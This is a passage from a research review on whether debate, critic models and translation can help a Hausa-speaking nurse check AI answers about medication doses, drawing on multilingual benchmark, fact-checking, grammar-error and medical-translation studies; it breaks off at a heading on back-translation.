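Much of the evidence that models reason worse outside English comes from MGSM, a test introduced in *Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (2022). It has 250 English problems and translations into ten other languages. In November 2025, Peter, Vilar and colleagues at Google showed in *Mind the Gap... or Not?* that faults in the test had produced much of the gap between English and other languages. They became suspicious of the test because models did badly in French, which has plenty of training data. GPT-5, for example, scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French.

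They found two main faults. Some translations had changed the problem, and the program that extracted the answers misread numbers. It treated every full stop as a decimal point, so it read 2.000, a common way to write two thousand in French, as 2. It also couldn't handle Bengali numerals. Better extraction alone raised Gemma 3 27B's score in Bengali from 45.2% to 86.4%.

Peter and colleagues then looked for problems that most strong models got wrong in a given language, and had Gemini translate them again. If models still failed, they repeated the process or reworded the English original. Together with the better extraction, this shrank most of the gaps:

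| Model | Language | Points behind English before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | French | 17.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 | Swahili | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Bengali | 53.2 | 8.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Swahili | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| GPT OSS 20B | Swahili | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The gap nearly disappeared in the strongest models, but most of the Swahili gap remained in the two smallest open models, which are closest to what an offline clinic could run.

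#### A correct solution that looks wrong

In one German problem, the translator turned "5 less" into "5 times less". In an example with invented prices, a watermelon costs $10, and an orange costs 5 less. How much do one watermelon and two oranges cost?

| | "5 less" | "5 times less" |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an orange | 10 − 5 = $5 | 10 ÷ 5 = $2 |
| Total | 10 + 2 × 5 = $20 | 10 + 2 × 2 = $14 |

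A model that reads the German version reasons correctly and answers $14, but it is marked wrong because the answer key has $20. A judge who reads only German would approve each step, while a judge with the English original would object to the division. If two debaters received different versions, each could honestly accuse the other of a mistake. The judge would have to compare the two questions to settle the argument, because checking the arithmetic wouldn't be enough.

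Translation errors can also go unnoticed. In another German problem, the translator changed Tuesday to Thursday, but most models guessed what the question meant and still answered correctly.

#### What the correction leaves open

The strongest models' scores are near-perfect partly because Peter and colleagues kept revising problems until strong models could solve them. They also warn that MGSM is now too easy to show differences between the best models. Swahili is the only African language in the test.

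Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026), in *MGSM-Pro*, added Amharic, Igbo, Yoruba and Twi. They also wrote new versions of each problem with different names and numbers and an irrelevant sentence. Gemini 3.0 Pro was the most accurate model they tested:

| Language | Original problems | New numbers and an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|
| English | 98.0% | 93.2% |
| Swahili | 97.6% | 92.4% |
| Igbo | 89.9% | 81.2% |
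| Yoruba | 86.3% | 80.9% |
| Twi | 77.8% | 69.1% |

Bad translations may also cause some of these gaps. Peter and colleagues nearly closed the French gap for an earlier Gemini model by correcting the test, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's French score of only 90.7% was on the original, uncorrected problems. The Twi gap is almost three times as large as the French one, so similar errors are unlikely to explain all of it.

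Xu and colleagues told the models to reason in English, so poor reasoning in Twi can't explain the gap either. The models probably misunderstood some of the questions. But Xu and colleagues switched off extended reasoning or kept it to a minimum, and the models might have done better with more.

Careful translation doesn't remove the gap for open models. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) had native speakers translate and check 100 problem templates in 15 languages. Of the language features they measured, the amount of web text in the language mattered most. An increase of one standard deviation in that amount, on a logarithmic scale, roughly doubled the odds of a correct answer. They estimate that a model with 32 billion parameters does about as well in Marathi as one with 10 billion does in English. Larger models and models that wrote out their reasoning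 had smaller gaps. The test includes no language from sub-Saharan Africa, so it gives no direct estimate for Hausa.

The correction of MGSM also gives little evidence about tasks without numerical answers. Peter and colleagues could find bad translations because each problem had a known answer and several models could already solve it. Neither may be true of a Hausa explanation of why a dose is unsafe. Errors in the test could make the language gap look larger or smaller than it is. For example, if a mistranslated question is easier than the original, a model will seem better in Hausa than it is.

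### A better trace or a readable one

The main argument for an English trace is that the model's answer is more likely to be right, while a Hausa trace is favored because the nurse can check it. Which matters more depends on how much accuracy the model loses by reasoning in Hausa and how many extra mistakes the nurse catches by reading the trace.

Let e_E be the share of wrong answers when the model reasons in English and e_H the share when it reasons in Hausa. The nurse catches a share b of wrong answers without a readable trace and a share d with one. Fewer wrong answers get past the nurse with the Hausa trace if

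e_H(1 − d) < e_E(1 − b), or d > 1 − (1 − b) × e_E/e_H

Suppose a judge catches 20% of wrong answers without a readable trace. In Zhao and colleagues' Swahili results, R1-Llama-70B made 37 errors per 100 questions when it reasoned mostly in English and 38 when it reasoned in Swahili. With the Swahili trace, the judge would need to catch 22% of the errors to miss no more errors than before. Qwen3-14B's errors rose from 52 to 76, so the judge would need to catch 45%.

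The formula doesn't account for the loss of correct answers. Qwen3-14B gave 48 correct answers per 100 with mostly English reasoning and 24 with Swahili reasoning. Even a judge who caught every mistake would have half as many usable answers with Swahili reasoning. For the nurse, that could mean many more calls to a pharmacist.

None of these studies measured d, the number that matters most. Qi and colleagues acknowledge they only assumed that people benefit from reading traces in their own language. Traces can run to tens of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that models process, so a busy nurse is unlikely to read one in full. A fluent trace might also make a wrong dose more convincing.

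The nurse may not need the whole trace. The model could reason in English and then list, in Hausa, the patient's weight, the weight band and the number of tablets for that band. The nurse can check these against the file and the chart, if there is one. A critic could also read the English trace and point out any step that the Hausa reply leaves out or changes, though none of these studies tested that.

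A short list can still misrepresent how the model got the dose. The nurse can do a rough check by asking the same question about a much heavier patient. If the model gives a different weight band but the same number of tablets, it probably didn't use the band to work out the dose.

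## Finding errors in weakly supported languages

A critic can take over some of the nurse's checking only if it explains what is wrong with an answer. Suppose a model recommends three tablets a day for a patient whose weight calls for two. The critic has to detect the error, trace it to the weight band, and explain it in Hausa clearly enough for the nurse to check against the patient's file. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) sets a similar standard for critiques of video captions, which must be accurate, identify every error and explain how to fix each one.

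Most multilingual tests only measure whether a model notices errors, usually by asking it whether a statement is true.

### Accepting true statements and rejecting false ones

Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *SWORD*, tested this with facts from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a subject, a property and an object. They took 500 true facts and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object with a related or random item. In an invented example, "Kano is in Nigeria" might become "Kano is in Niger" (related) or "Kano is in a trombone" (random). They used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write each version as a sentence in English, German, French, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Korean and Japanese. Five models then classified each sentence as true or false.

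The table compares German and Korean, using the false statements with a related subject. The last column averages the other two, so a model that always answered "true" would get 50%.

| Model | True statements accepted (German / Korean) | False statements rejected (German / Korean) | Average (German / Korean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85.4% / 88.4% | 55.6% / 29.4% | 70.5% / 58.9% |
| Mistral Nemo | 74.2% / 76.0% | 69.8% / 52.2% | 72.0% / 64.1% |
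| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% / 67.2% | 87.6% / 84.8% | 79.9% / 76.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.4% / 21.6% | 70.4% / 74.8% | 56.9% / 48.2% |

Llama accepted a slightly larger share of true statements in Korean than in German, but it also accepted 71% of the false Korean statements, compared with 44% of the German ones. When Park and colleagues swapped the object instead of the subject, Llama rejected 58.0% of the false statements in German and 29.8% in Korean, a gap of 28 points. On a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama scored only about 5 points lower in Korean than in German.

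Llama does worse in Korean partly because it tends to accept statements as true. Its average score falls by less than its rejection rate, but it still drops from 70.5% to 58.9%, which is much closer to guessing. Qwen3-14B instead tends to reject statements. It rejected most false Korean statements but accepted only 22% of the true ones, so its high rejection rate doesn't show that it can recognise errors.

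The large gaps appeared in Llama and Mistral Nemo, both small models. Gemini showed little gap, although it may have had an advantage because it wrote the sentences. Limited language support could explain some of the results, since Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean or Japanese. But Mistral Nemo also did worse in both languages, even though its developers say it supports them.

None of the eight languages is low-resource, and Park and colleagues leave open whether the gaps extend to languages like Hausa. If small models struggle to reject false statements in Korean, they would probably struggle in Hausa too without special training.

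In 59 of 80 comparisons, the models also rejected false statements with a related item at least as often as ones with a random item, even though the random ones should be easier to spot. Park and colleagues suggest that the models rely on how familiar a combination of words is rather than on the fact itself. Familiarity wouldn't help much with the nurse's question, because "two tablets" and "three tablets" are both common phrases.

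### Signals that don't reach the verdict

A model that calls a false statement true may lack the relevant fact, or may have it but not use it in its answer. *Fair Fact-Checking* tries to separate these cases in eight open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,500 claims, half of them true, in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish.

They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random true claim as more likely true than a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a general tendency to say yes doesn't change the score. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts whether a claim is true from the model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the claim.

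The smallest Llama model scored 0.857 in English and 0.523 in Arabic, which is barely better than guessing. Yet the probe reached 0.871 in Arabic. The activations separated true claims from false ones quite well, but the model's stated verdict did not. These are the averages across all eight models:

| | English | Seven other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Probe | 0.935 | 0.910 |

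The probe also does slightly worse outside English, so the activations contain less information about truth in those languages. This accounts for just over half of the gap in the models' verdicts. The rest arises because the verdicts don't reflect some of the information that the activations do contain.

#### Correcting the activations

The researchers' correction, RoSh, is meant to recover this lost information by shifting and rotating the activations to line up with those for English. They illustrate it with an imaginary model, slightly simplified here, that represents each claim by two numbers and bases its verdict only on the first, with a positive value meaning "true".

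| | English | Arabic | Arabic after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | (2, 1), (2, −1) | (4, 7), (6, 7) | (2, 1), (2, −1) |
| False claims | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) | (4, 3), (6, 3) | (−2, 1), (−2, −1) |

In Arabic, the second number perfectly separates true claims from false ones, but the verdict doesn't depend on it, and the model labels every claim true. To correct this, RoSh subtracts the Arabic average, (5, 5), rotates the result 90 degrees clockwise and adds the English average, (0, 0). The first true claim goes from (4, 7) to (−1, 2) and then to (2, 1), which matches its English counterpart.

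Real activations have thousands of numbers. If h is an activation in the other language, μ is that language's average and R is the rotation, the correction is

h → (h − μ)R + μ_English

The researchers calculated R from 750 claims in both languages and tested it on the other 750. They applied it at up to three layers of each model, without changing the model's weights.

On average, RoSh closed 75% of the gap between English and the other languages. Accuracy outside English rose from 72.7% to 75.7%, and the smallest Llama's AUROC in Arabic rose from 0.523 to 0.841. When the researchers scrambled the pairing of claims between languages before calculating the rotation, performance fell well below that of the uncorrected models. The improvement therefore depends on pairing the right claims and doesn't come just from disturbing the activations.

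The gains were uneven. For example, DeepSeek-67B's AUROC in Arabic rose only from 0.642 to 0.658. The method also requires access to the model's internals and a set of matching claims in both languages. The researchers used claims with known answers to choose the layers. An offline clinic's open model would meet the first requirement, but someone would have to collect the Hausa claims.

RoSh might also have less to recover in Hausa. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) used activations to detect made-up answers in English, French, Bengali and Amharic. Detection worked almost as well in French as in English. It worked worst in Amharic, the least supported of the four, but was still better than chance. RoSh also improves only one-word verdicts, and nobody has shown that it helps a model explain what is wrong.

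### Errors of grammar and errors of fact

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) tested a different kind of error detection in 30 languages, including Kinyarwanda, Tigrinya, Fijian and Dzongkha. Professional linguists wrote sentences that relied on grammar rules absent from English. One Fijian sentence about eating fish, for example, uses *kana* ("to eat") where the grammar requires *kania* ("to eat something"). Models had to classify 100 sentences in each language as correct or incorrect, and half of the sentences contained an error.

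The best models at finding grammar errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5, scored only 0.36 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is guessing. Gemini caught 78% of the errors and accepted 58% of the correct sentences. Of the 53 models, 29 scored at or below zero. Some models that graded poorly were good translators. For example, GPT-5.5 led the translation test but scored 0.18 on grammar, even with high reasoning effort.

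These low scores don't mean that models can't recognise ordinary mistakes. The linguists could submit only sentences that had fooled at least two of five models, and Burkert and colleagues then chose the hardest ones. On sentences that they had not selected for difficulty, the results were very different:

| Model | Hardest sentences | Ordinary sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.36 | 0.94 |
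| Claude Fable 5 | 0.36 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning effort | 0.18 | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.16 | 0.68 |

Each language also had its own sentences, so a lower score in Fijian than in Nepali doesn't show that models are worse at Fijian. Scores are comparable only between models tested in the same language.

More reasoning helped most models find errors. GPT-5.5's score rose from −0.07 to 0.18 with high reasoning effort, but Mistral Small 4's score fell by 0.28 points when it reasoned before answering. Both models translated better with reasoning. Anyone choosing settings for a critic should therefore test them on finding errors, since settings that improve writing or translation may not improve error detection.

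A critic can be good at finding grammatical errors and bad at finding factual ones. A Hausa sentence telling a patient to take three tablets a day may be grammatical and still give the wrong dose, while one with a spelling mistake may give the right dose. The critic needs facts about the drug to recognise the wrong dose, and it could have learned those from English text, but English is little help in learning the rules of Hausa it needs to recognise a grammatical mistake.

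The critic in the clinic still needs a good grasp of grammar. If it misreads a negative or confuses who should take the drug, it may object to a claim that isn't in the answer. It also has to write its objection in Hausa. The M-GATE scores are only indirect evidence of how well it would read the answer or write the objection.

### Locating and explaining the mistake

A critic that notices an error may still point to the wrong place. Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Lie, We Learn*, built a dataset of marked errors in 14 languages and found that models trained specifically to mark the exact false words did best. Abdallah and El-Beltagy (2025), in *HalluSearch at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, had a system search for evidence before marking errors, but it had trouble in languages with little online coverage. That is a bad sign for Hausa, where there may be no local-language page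 to find, though the critic could search English sources if they are good enough.

For the nurse, the critic also has to explain why the marked words are wrong. An earlier study, *Multilingual Performance Biases of Large Language Models in Education* (Gupta, Pal Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), tested six models on a similar skill in English, Hindi, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu, Ukrainian and Czech. In one task, a model saw a student's wrong answer to a mathematics question and chose which of four misconceptions had caused it. In another, it chose which of four pieces of feedback fitted the wrong answer.

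One question in the feedback task is about a film that starts at 8.50 pm and lasts 2 hours and 52 minutes. A student answers that it ends at 11.02 pm. The right feedback is to remind the student that an hour has 60 minutes, not 100. A critic that outputs only "11.02 is wrong" identifies the error but gives the student little help in fixing it.

| Language | GPT-4o: misconception | GPT-4o: feedback | Llama 3.1 405B: misconception | Llama 3.1 405B: feedback |
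|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 97.6% | 53.4% | 96.2% | 38.2% |
| Hindi | 94.5% | 48.7% | 93.2% | 35.6% |
| Telugu | 95.2% | 45.2% | 92.2% | 27.6% |

These results are for questions in each language with instructions in English. Guessing would score 25%. Identifying misconceptions was easy in every language, partly because the wrong options came from unrelated questions. Choosing feedback was much harder, even in English. The six models scored between 17% and 53% in English and usually lower in other languages.

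The feedback task may exaggerate the difficulty. Models often chose the explanation of the correct answer because it gave the student the most information, but the test counted this choice as wrong. The nurse might be happy with such an explanation. Machine translation could also account for some of the drop outside English.

Translating the instructions sometimes lowered feedback scores sharply. GPT-4o's score fell from 45.2% to 13.9% in Telugu but barely changed in Arabic. A clinic could therefore give the critic its instructions in English even if the critique has to be in Hausa.

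Gupta and colleagues also had each model tutor a weaker model that had been told to keep its wrong answer unless it saw a good reason to change. With GPT-4o as tutor, the student reached the right answer in 96% of conversations in English, 95% in Hindi, 77.5% in Telugu and 65.5% in Czech. This is closer to persuading a judge, because the tutor already had the answer and only had to explain it. But the student may also have struggled with the language, so the lower rates aren't necessarily due to the tutor's explanations. The rate was lower in Czech than in Telugu even though Czech has more online text, possibly because the models kept switching between formal and informal Czech.

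#### No direct test of written critiques

No published study seems to have tested whether model-written critiques of factual answers help a person judge those answers in a low-resource language. The closest work, *How Ready Are Generative Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024), had people assess models' explanations of grammatical errors in Bengali. GPT-4, the best model tested, gave a wrong explanation 36% of the time and named the wrong error type 27% of the time. Llama 2 7B gave a wrong explanation 46% of the time.

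These models are old, and a follow-up, *Leveraging Prompt-Tuning for Bengali Grammatical Error Explanation Using Large Language Models* (2025), improved the results by tuning the prompts. Bengali also has far more digital text than Hausa. Still, the Bengali work shows that finding an error and explaining it correctly need separate scores.

Researchers could test factual critiques on texts from an existing benchmark, *BLUFF* by Lucas, Murtagh-White and colleagues (2026), which contains more than 202,000 samples in 79 languages for detecting false and machine-written content. They could have models criticise some of these texts and ask native speakers whether each criticism is correct and easy to check.

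### When the judge knows more than the critic

Elasky and colleagues found that a critic has to classify answers better than the unaided judge, and the SWORD results suggest that whether it does can depend on the language. Suppose half of such statements are true, and a judge working alone classifies 65% of them correctly in both German and Korean. Llama 3.1 8B would do better than the judge in German, at 70.5%, but worse in Korean, at 58.9%. Gemini 2.5 Flash would do better in both.

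A correction like RoSh could matter when the model and the judge are about equally accurate. It raised the smallest Llama's average accuracy outside English from 67.1% to 73.6%, which would make it more accurate than a judge who scores 70% alone.

The comparison with Wikidata also leaves out an important advantage of native judges, their local knowledge. Park and colleagues used only facts whose subjects and objects had names in all eight languages, which favours internationally known people and places. A nurse in northern Nigeria may know what the local pharmacy stocks, what patients call a drug and which clinic handles complications, all of which a model may not know. Even frontier models correctly answered fewer than a third of Afolabi and colleagues' questions about Nigerian statistics.

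So the nurse and the critic may each be better at different questions. In this invented example, they judge 60 answers about general medicine and 40 that depend on local knowledge:

| Who decides | General medicine | Local knowledge | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse alone | 36 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 72 |
| Critic on everything | 51 of 60 | 22 of 40 | 73 |
| Critic on general medicine, nurse on local matters | 51 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 87 |

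The critic is only one point more accurate than the nurse on average, but the nurse could gain 15 points by trusting it on the right questions. Even a critic that was slightly less accurate than the nurse overall could be useful in this way. An experiment that reported only average accuracy, or used only internationally known facts, would not show how their relative accuracy varies by question.

The nurse may not always know which kind of question it is. Dosing looks like general medicine, but the number of tablets depends on the strength of the clinic's combined tablets. The critic should state which strength it assumed so that the nurse can correct it.

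Another option is to give the critic more local knowledge. *Ask a Local* (2025) compares how improbable each part of a text is according to several specialised models, and marks likely errors where the models differ widely. The researchers tested it in 14 languages, including Basque, Farsi and Hindi, but not in any sub-Saharan African language. A model trained on Hausa text might recognise a local drug name that a general model would flag as a possible error, though it could also be weaker at medicine.

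### False alarms

A critic that objects to every answer is useless, even though it catches every error. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) describes false positives as a significant challenge when marking errors in several languages, and OpenAI's code critic also reported bugs that didn't exist.

The number of false alarms depends heavily on how many answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 wrong, and Llama 3.1 8B criticises the answers with the error rates in the SWORD table. In English, it rejects 76.4% of false statements and accepts 80.1% of true ones.

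| Language | Errors caught, out of 100 | False alarms, out of 900 | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 76 | 179 | 30% |
| German | 56 | 131 | 30% |
| Korean | 29 | 104 | 22% |

In all three languages, most of the critic's objections are wrong, because there are nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. Korean has the fewest false alarms, but only because the critic objects less often in Korean, where it misses 71 of the 100 errors. If each objection takes three minutes to check, the judge spends more than five hours on the 104 false alarms in Korean. A judge who finds that nearly four in five objections are wrong may also stop reading them.

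When more of the original answers are wrong, a larger share of the same critic's objections will be right. With 300 wrong answers instead of 100, about 52% of its Korean objections would be right. An increase like this could easily happen in practice. Thoresen and Smart (2026), in *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, used automated classifiers to look for made-up content in answers in English, Danish, German and Icelandic. They found more of it in the lower-resource languages, especially Icelandic, where up to 60% of one very small model's answers contained some. But the Korean critic would still miss 212 of the 300 errors, so a higher share of correct objections doesn't mean that the answers are safe to use.

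Local facts are a likely source of false alarms. A critic trained mostly on guidelines from other countries might object to a correct answer that follows Nigerian ones. The nurse can dismiss the objection in seconds if the critic names the guideline it used, but may need to look up the treatment or call someone if the critic just calls it "not standard".

A clinic could set the critic to object only when it is fairly confident. It would then raise fewer false alarms but miss more errors. The right cut-off would probably differ by language. In Korean, Llama objects too rarely and Qwen3-14B far too often. *Fair Fact-Checking* sets a separate cut-off for each language using claims with known answers. Doing the same for Hausa would require medical answers that Hausa-speaking clinicians have already checked.

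## Translation between the models and the judge

The models can argue in English while another model translates the debate into Hausa. This avoids many of the debaters' weaknesses in Hausa, but the translation can introduce errors. If an argument looks weak in Hausa, the nurse can't tell whether it was weak in English or became weak in translation.

### Where the translation can fail

All the errors in this table are invented.

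| Step | What can go wrong | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse's question goes into English | "has finished two months of treatment" becomes "has two months of treatment left" | the nurse, if the system restates the question in Hausa before the debate |
| The models debate in English | both argue well about the wrong stage of treatment | neither debater, because both have the same English question |
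| The arguments go into Hausa | one side's argument loses a condition | someone who reads both languages |
| Quotations go into Hausa | a line from the dosing chart changes, and the nurse takes it for the chart's own wording | the nurse, if the original line is also on the page |
| The nurse's follow-up question goes into English | the debater answers a slightly different question | the nurse, who may think the debater is being evasive |

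An error in the first step is especially dangerous because it gives the debaters nothing to disagree about. As with the mistranslated MGSM problems, they could reason correctly and still answer the wrong question. The nurse's own wording can also cause trouble. A fluent speaker wrote the Hausa questions for Gabriel and colleagues, yet one about traditional remedies used *agbo*, a Yoruba word.

Small changes to a question may affect the answer more than their size suggests. In *HealMed* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), bilingual medical experts corrected machine translations of medical test questions, changing only about 1% of the words in Zulu and 2% in Swahili. But models' accuracy on the multiple-choice and logic questions moved by an average of 5.8 points in Zulu and 3.8 in Swahili, in either direction. Some of this may be chance, since the individual sets of questions were small.

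If the nurse speaks the follow-up questions instead of typing them, the system also has to recognise the speech. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters*, a small study of real clinic conversations, found frequent errors that mattered clinically.

### Small errors that change a verdict

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) counts an error as major if it materially changes the meaning, for example by reversing a negative, leaving out essential content or adding something unsupported. In a debate about a dose, one or two words can be enough. In these invented examples, the patient weighs 38 kg and the correct dose is two tablets:

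| Type of error | The debater writes in English | The nurse reads in Hausa | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | "Three tablets is not the dose for 38 kg." | "Three tablets is the dose for 38 kg." | the critic seems to approve the wrong dose |
| Quantity | "Two tablets, once a day." | "Two tablets, twice a day." | the dose doubles |
| Condition | "Three is right if the patient weighs over 40 kg." | "Three is right because the patient weighs over 40 kg." | a condition becomes a false fact |
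| Doubt | "The chart probably says two." | "The chart says two." | a guess looks like a quotation |

All four Hausa sentences would read naturally. The nurse could catch the false weight by checking the patient's file, but would have no similar way to catch the other three errors.

Simple negation may be the least serious of these problems. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (Nguyen, Buntine and colleagues, 2026) found that six fairly small open models almost always preserved it when translating between English and languages such as French, Vietnamese and Chinese. But the test sentences mostly had a single clause and an explicit "not", and none of the languages was low-resource. A sentence with a second clause, such as "Don't give three unless the patient has gained weight", is harder to translate.

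Translation tools also make errors with technical terms. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined translations of Galen, an ancient Greek physician. Critical errors clustered around specialised terms that are rare in surviving Greek texts, and readers who didn't know Greek could miss them because the English was fluent. In *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, translators reported wrong or unclear medical acronyms from all three tools tested, including ChatGPT-4.

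### Error rates in medical translation

*Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025) compared machine and professional translations of 148 short passages from instructions that a children's hospital in Seattle had given to families. Professional translators scored the translations without knowing which were by machine. The table gives the share of passages with a translation error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

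| Language | Machine translation | Professional translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% |

In one example, "changes in sensation" after surgery became "changes in poetry". A nurse would notice that error but might miss another, in which a sentence about taking medication was left out.

The Somali figure probably overstates the risk with current models. The hospital used a specialised translation program because its staff worried that a language model would make things up. But *OpenWHO* (2025) found that language models translated health texts into low-resource languages better than such programs did, and newer models have since scored higher on low-resource translation in M-GATE.

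Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation*, found almost no difference between high- and low-resource languages. They had four frontier models translate 22 patient leaflets into eight languages and back into English, then measured how similar the result was to the original. On a scale from 0 to 1, Haitian Creole scored 0.955, Tagalog 0.950 and Spanish 0.954.

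This is encouraging for conveying a leaflet's general meaning, but much less so for conveying a dose correctly. Anyaegbuna and colleagues acknowledge that such scores can miss an invented dose or a change from "take" to "do not take". The low-resource translations also matched professional translations less closely than the high-resource ones did.

Experts' ratings of translations into African languages vary a lot. In *CLINIC* (2025), bilingual reviewers gave health questions an average of 4.03 out of 5 in Hausa, 3.45 in Somali and 3.41 in Swahili. These averages are weak evidence of how the languages compare, because each comes from only 25 samples, and French scored just 3.47. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) used 300 samples per language and reported average accuracy of 4.93 in French, 4.41 in Swahili and 3.74 in Yoruba. There seem to be no comparable error rates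 for legal translation into low-resource languages.

### Translating there and back

Checking a translation normally takes someone who reads both languages. A round trip avoids this by translating an English text into another language and back, so a judge only has to compare the two English versions. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) used this method in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*. They sent 200 English texts, including research abstracts and informal messages, through eight chains of four languages each. One model did all five translations in a chain, including the last back into English.

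An automated judge compared the result with the original and deducted 1 point for a minor error, 5 for a major one and 25 for a critical one. A text passed if it scored at least 80. The table gives pass rates for three models.

| Languages between English and English | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0% | 90.5% | 70.0% |
| Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0% | 90.5% | 79.5% |
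| Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0% | 86.0% | 68.5% |
| Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5% | 61.5% | 46.5% |
| Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0% | 92.5% | 60.5% |
| Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5% | 90.0% | 50.0% |
| Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5% | 60.0% | 2.0% |
| Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0% | 4.0% | 0.0% |

Skorobogat and colleagues class the first three chains as high-resource and the last two as low-resource. Gemini 3 Flash's average pass rate was 97.0% on the high-resource chains and 59.2% on the low-resource ones. The drop looked smaller when the judge rated each text from 0 to 100, where Gemini fell from 93.0 to 79.4. Every other model fell further on that scale. Gemma 3 27B, for example, fell from 84.8 to 24.5.

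The choice of translator matters a lot. On the chain that includes Hausa, Gemma 3 27B almost always failed, while the newer and only slightly larger Gemma 4 31B passed 60% of the time. Both are open models, so a clinic with a powerful enough computer could run either offline.

Passing also doesn't guarantee that a text is safe to act on. Four major errors lower the score by 20 points, so a paragraph could contain four changes of meaning and still pass.

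#### Why a round trip can be too harsh or too kind

A round-trip translation can overstate the error because the nurse reads only the Hausa version. If the Hausa is correct but the model makes a mistake translating it back into English, the text still loses points. In the African chain, the mistake could also be in the Swahili, Arabic or Amharic version.

Back-translation can understate the error if the return translation corrects mistakes made in the first. Suppose a model invents a Hausa phrase for "weight band" that no nurse would understand. The same model may still translate that phrase back into perfect English. It could also leave difficult words in English, so they come back unchanged, or restore a missing "per day" in the return translation because doses are usually daily.

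Anyaegbuna and colleagues tested two of these possibilities. Scores barely changed when a different model did the return translation, and low-resource translations that kept more English medical terms didn't score higher. So neither effect seems to have inflated their results. But two models can make the same mistake, and the study's similarity measure could miss small repairs.

Skorobogat and colleagues argue that repairs are less of a problem with current models, because stronger models often carry awkward wording through the chain instead of fixing it. They also tested 60 texts with features that are traditionally hard to translate, such as idioms and ambiguous words, and the models ranked in much the same order as before. But this was another round-trip test, so the similar ranking doesn't show that the intermediate translations were good.

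Their other main evidence is that round-trip scores ranked six model versions almost exactly as users did on LMArena, a website where people compare models' answers. The comparison covered seven widely used languages, including French and Chinese, but no low-resource ones, so it doesn't show whether a Hausa speaker would agree with the scores.

### How translation errors add up

Suppose the nurse's verdict depends on 12 sentences, and each has a probability p of reaching the nurse without an error that could change the verdict. If errors in different sentences are independent, the probability that all 12 arrive without such an error is p¹². The table also shows this probability for shorter arguments.

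| Chance that one sentence survives | Six sentences | 12 sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.28 |

For the whole argument to survive 95% of the time, each sentence would need to survive about 99.6% of the time.

Real errors probably aren't independent. A model that mistranslates "weight band" once is likely to do it throughout the debate. If errors cluster like this, more debates will have none. In the extreme case, where 10% of debates have an error in every sentence and the rest have no errors, the chance that all 12 sentences are translated correctly is 90% instead of 28%. But in the affected debates, the nurse would have no correct sentence to compare with the wrong ones.

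*Beyond translation*, a review of AI interpreting in healthcare, cites a 2025 study of machine-translated hospital instructions. When English instructions were translated into Russian, about 89% of sentences from GPT-4 and 80% from Google Translate had no errors that could affect understanding or instructions. At those rates, 12 sentences would all be free of such errors only 25% of the time with GPT-4 and 7% with Google Translate. But at most 6% of the sets of instructions contained a potentially harmful error, so most of the errors were not potentially harmful. Even a serious error may not lead to a wrong verdict, because a debater may make the same point twice or the nurse may ask about a sentence that seems odd.

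Translation errors are also more likely to damage longer arguments, and a refutation is usually longer than the claim it answers. Suppose a false claim takes one sentence, its refutation takes six, and each sentence has an independent 90% chance of being translated correctly. The claim then arrives intact in 90% of debates, but the whole refutation does so in only 53%. A translator that is equally accurate for both debaters could therefore still hurt the honest one more.

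### Safeguards and their costs

#### A second translation

A second model could translate the same English debate, and a program could flag any differences in numbers, negatives or drug names. This roughly doubles the cost of translation, and someone still has to decide which version is right. The comparison also misses errors that both models make. If each model mistranslates 10% of the decisive sentences, both will be wrong on 1% of them if their errors are independent, and on 5% if half of their errors coincide. Using models from different developers might reduce the overlap, but agreement between them wouldn't prove that the Hausa is correct.

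#### Back-translation

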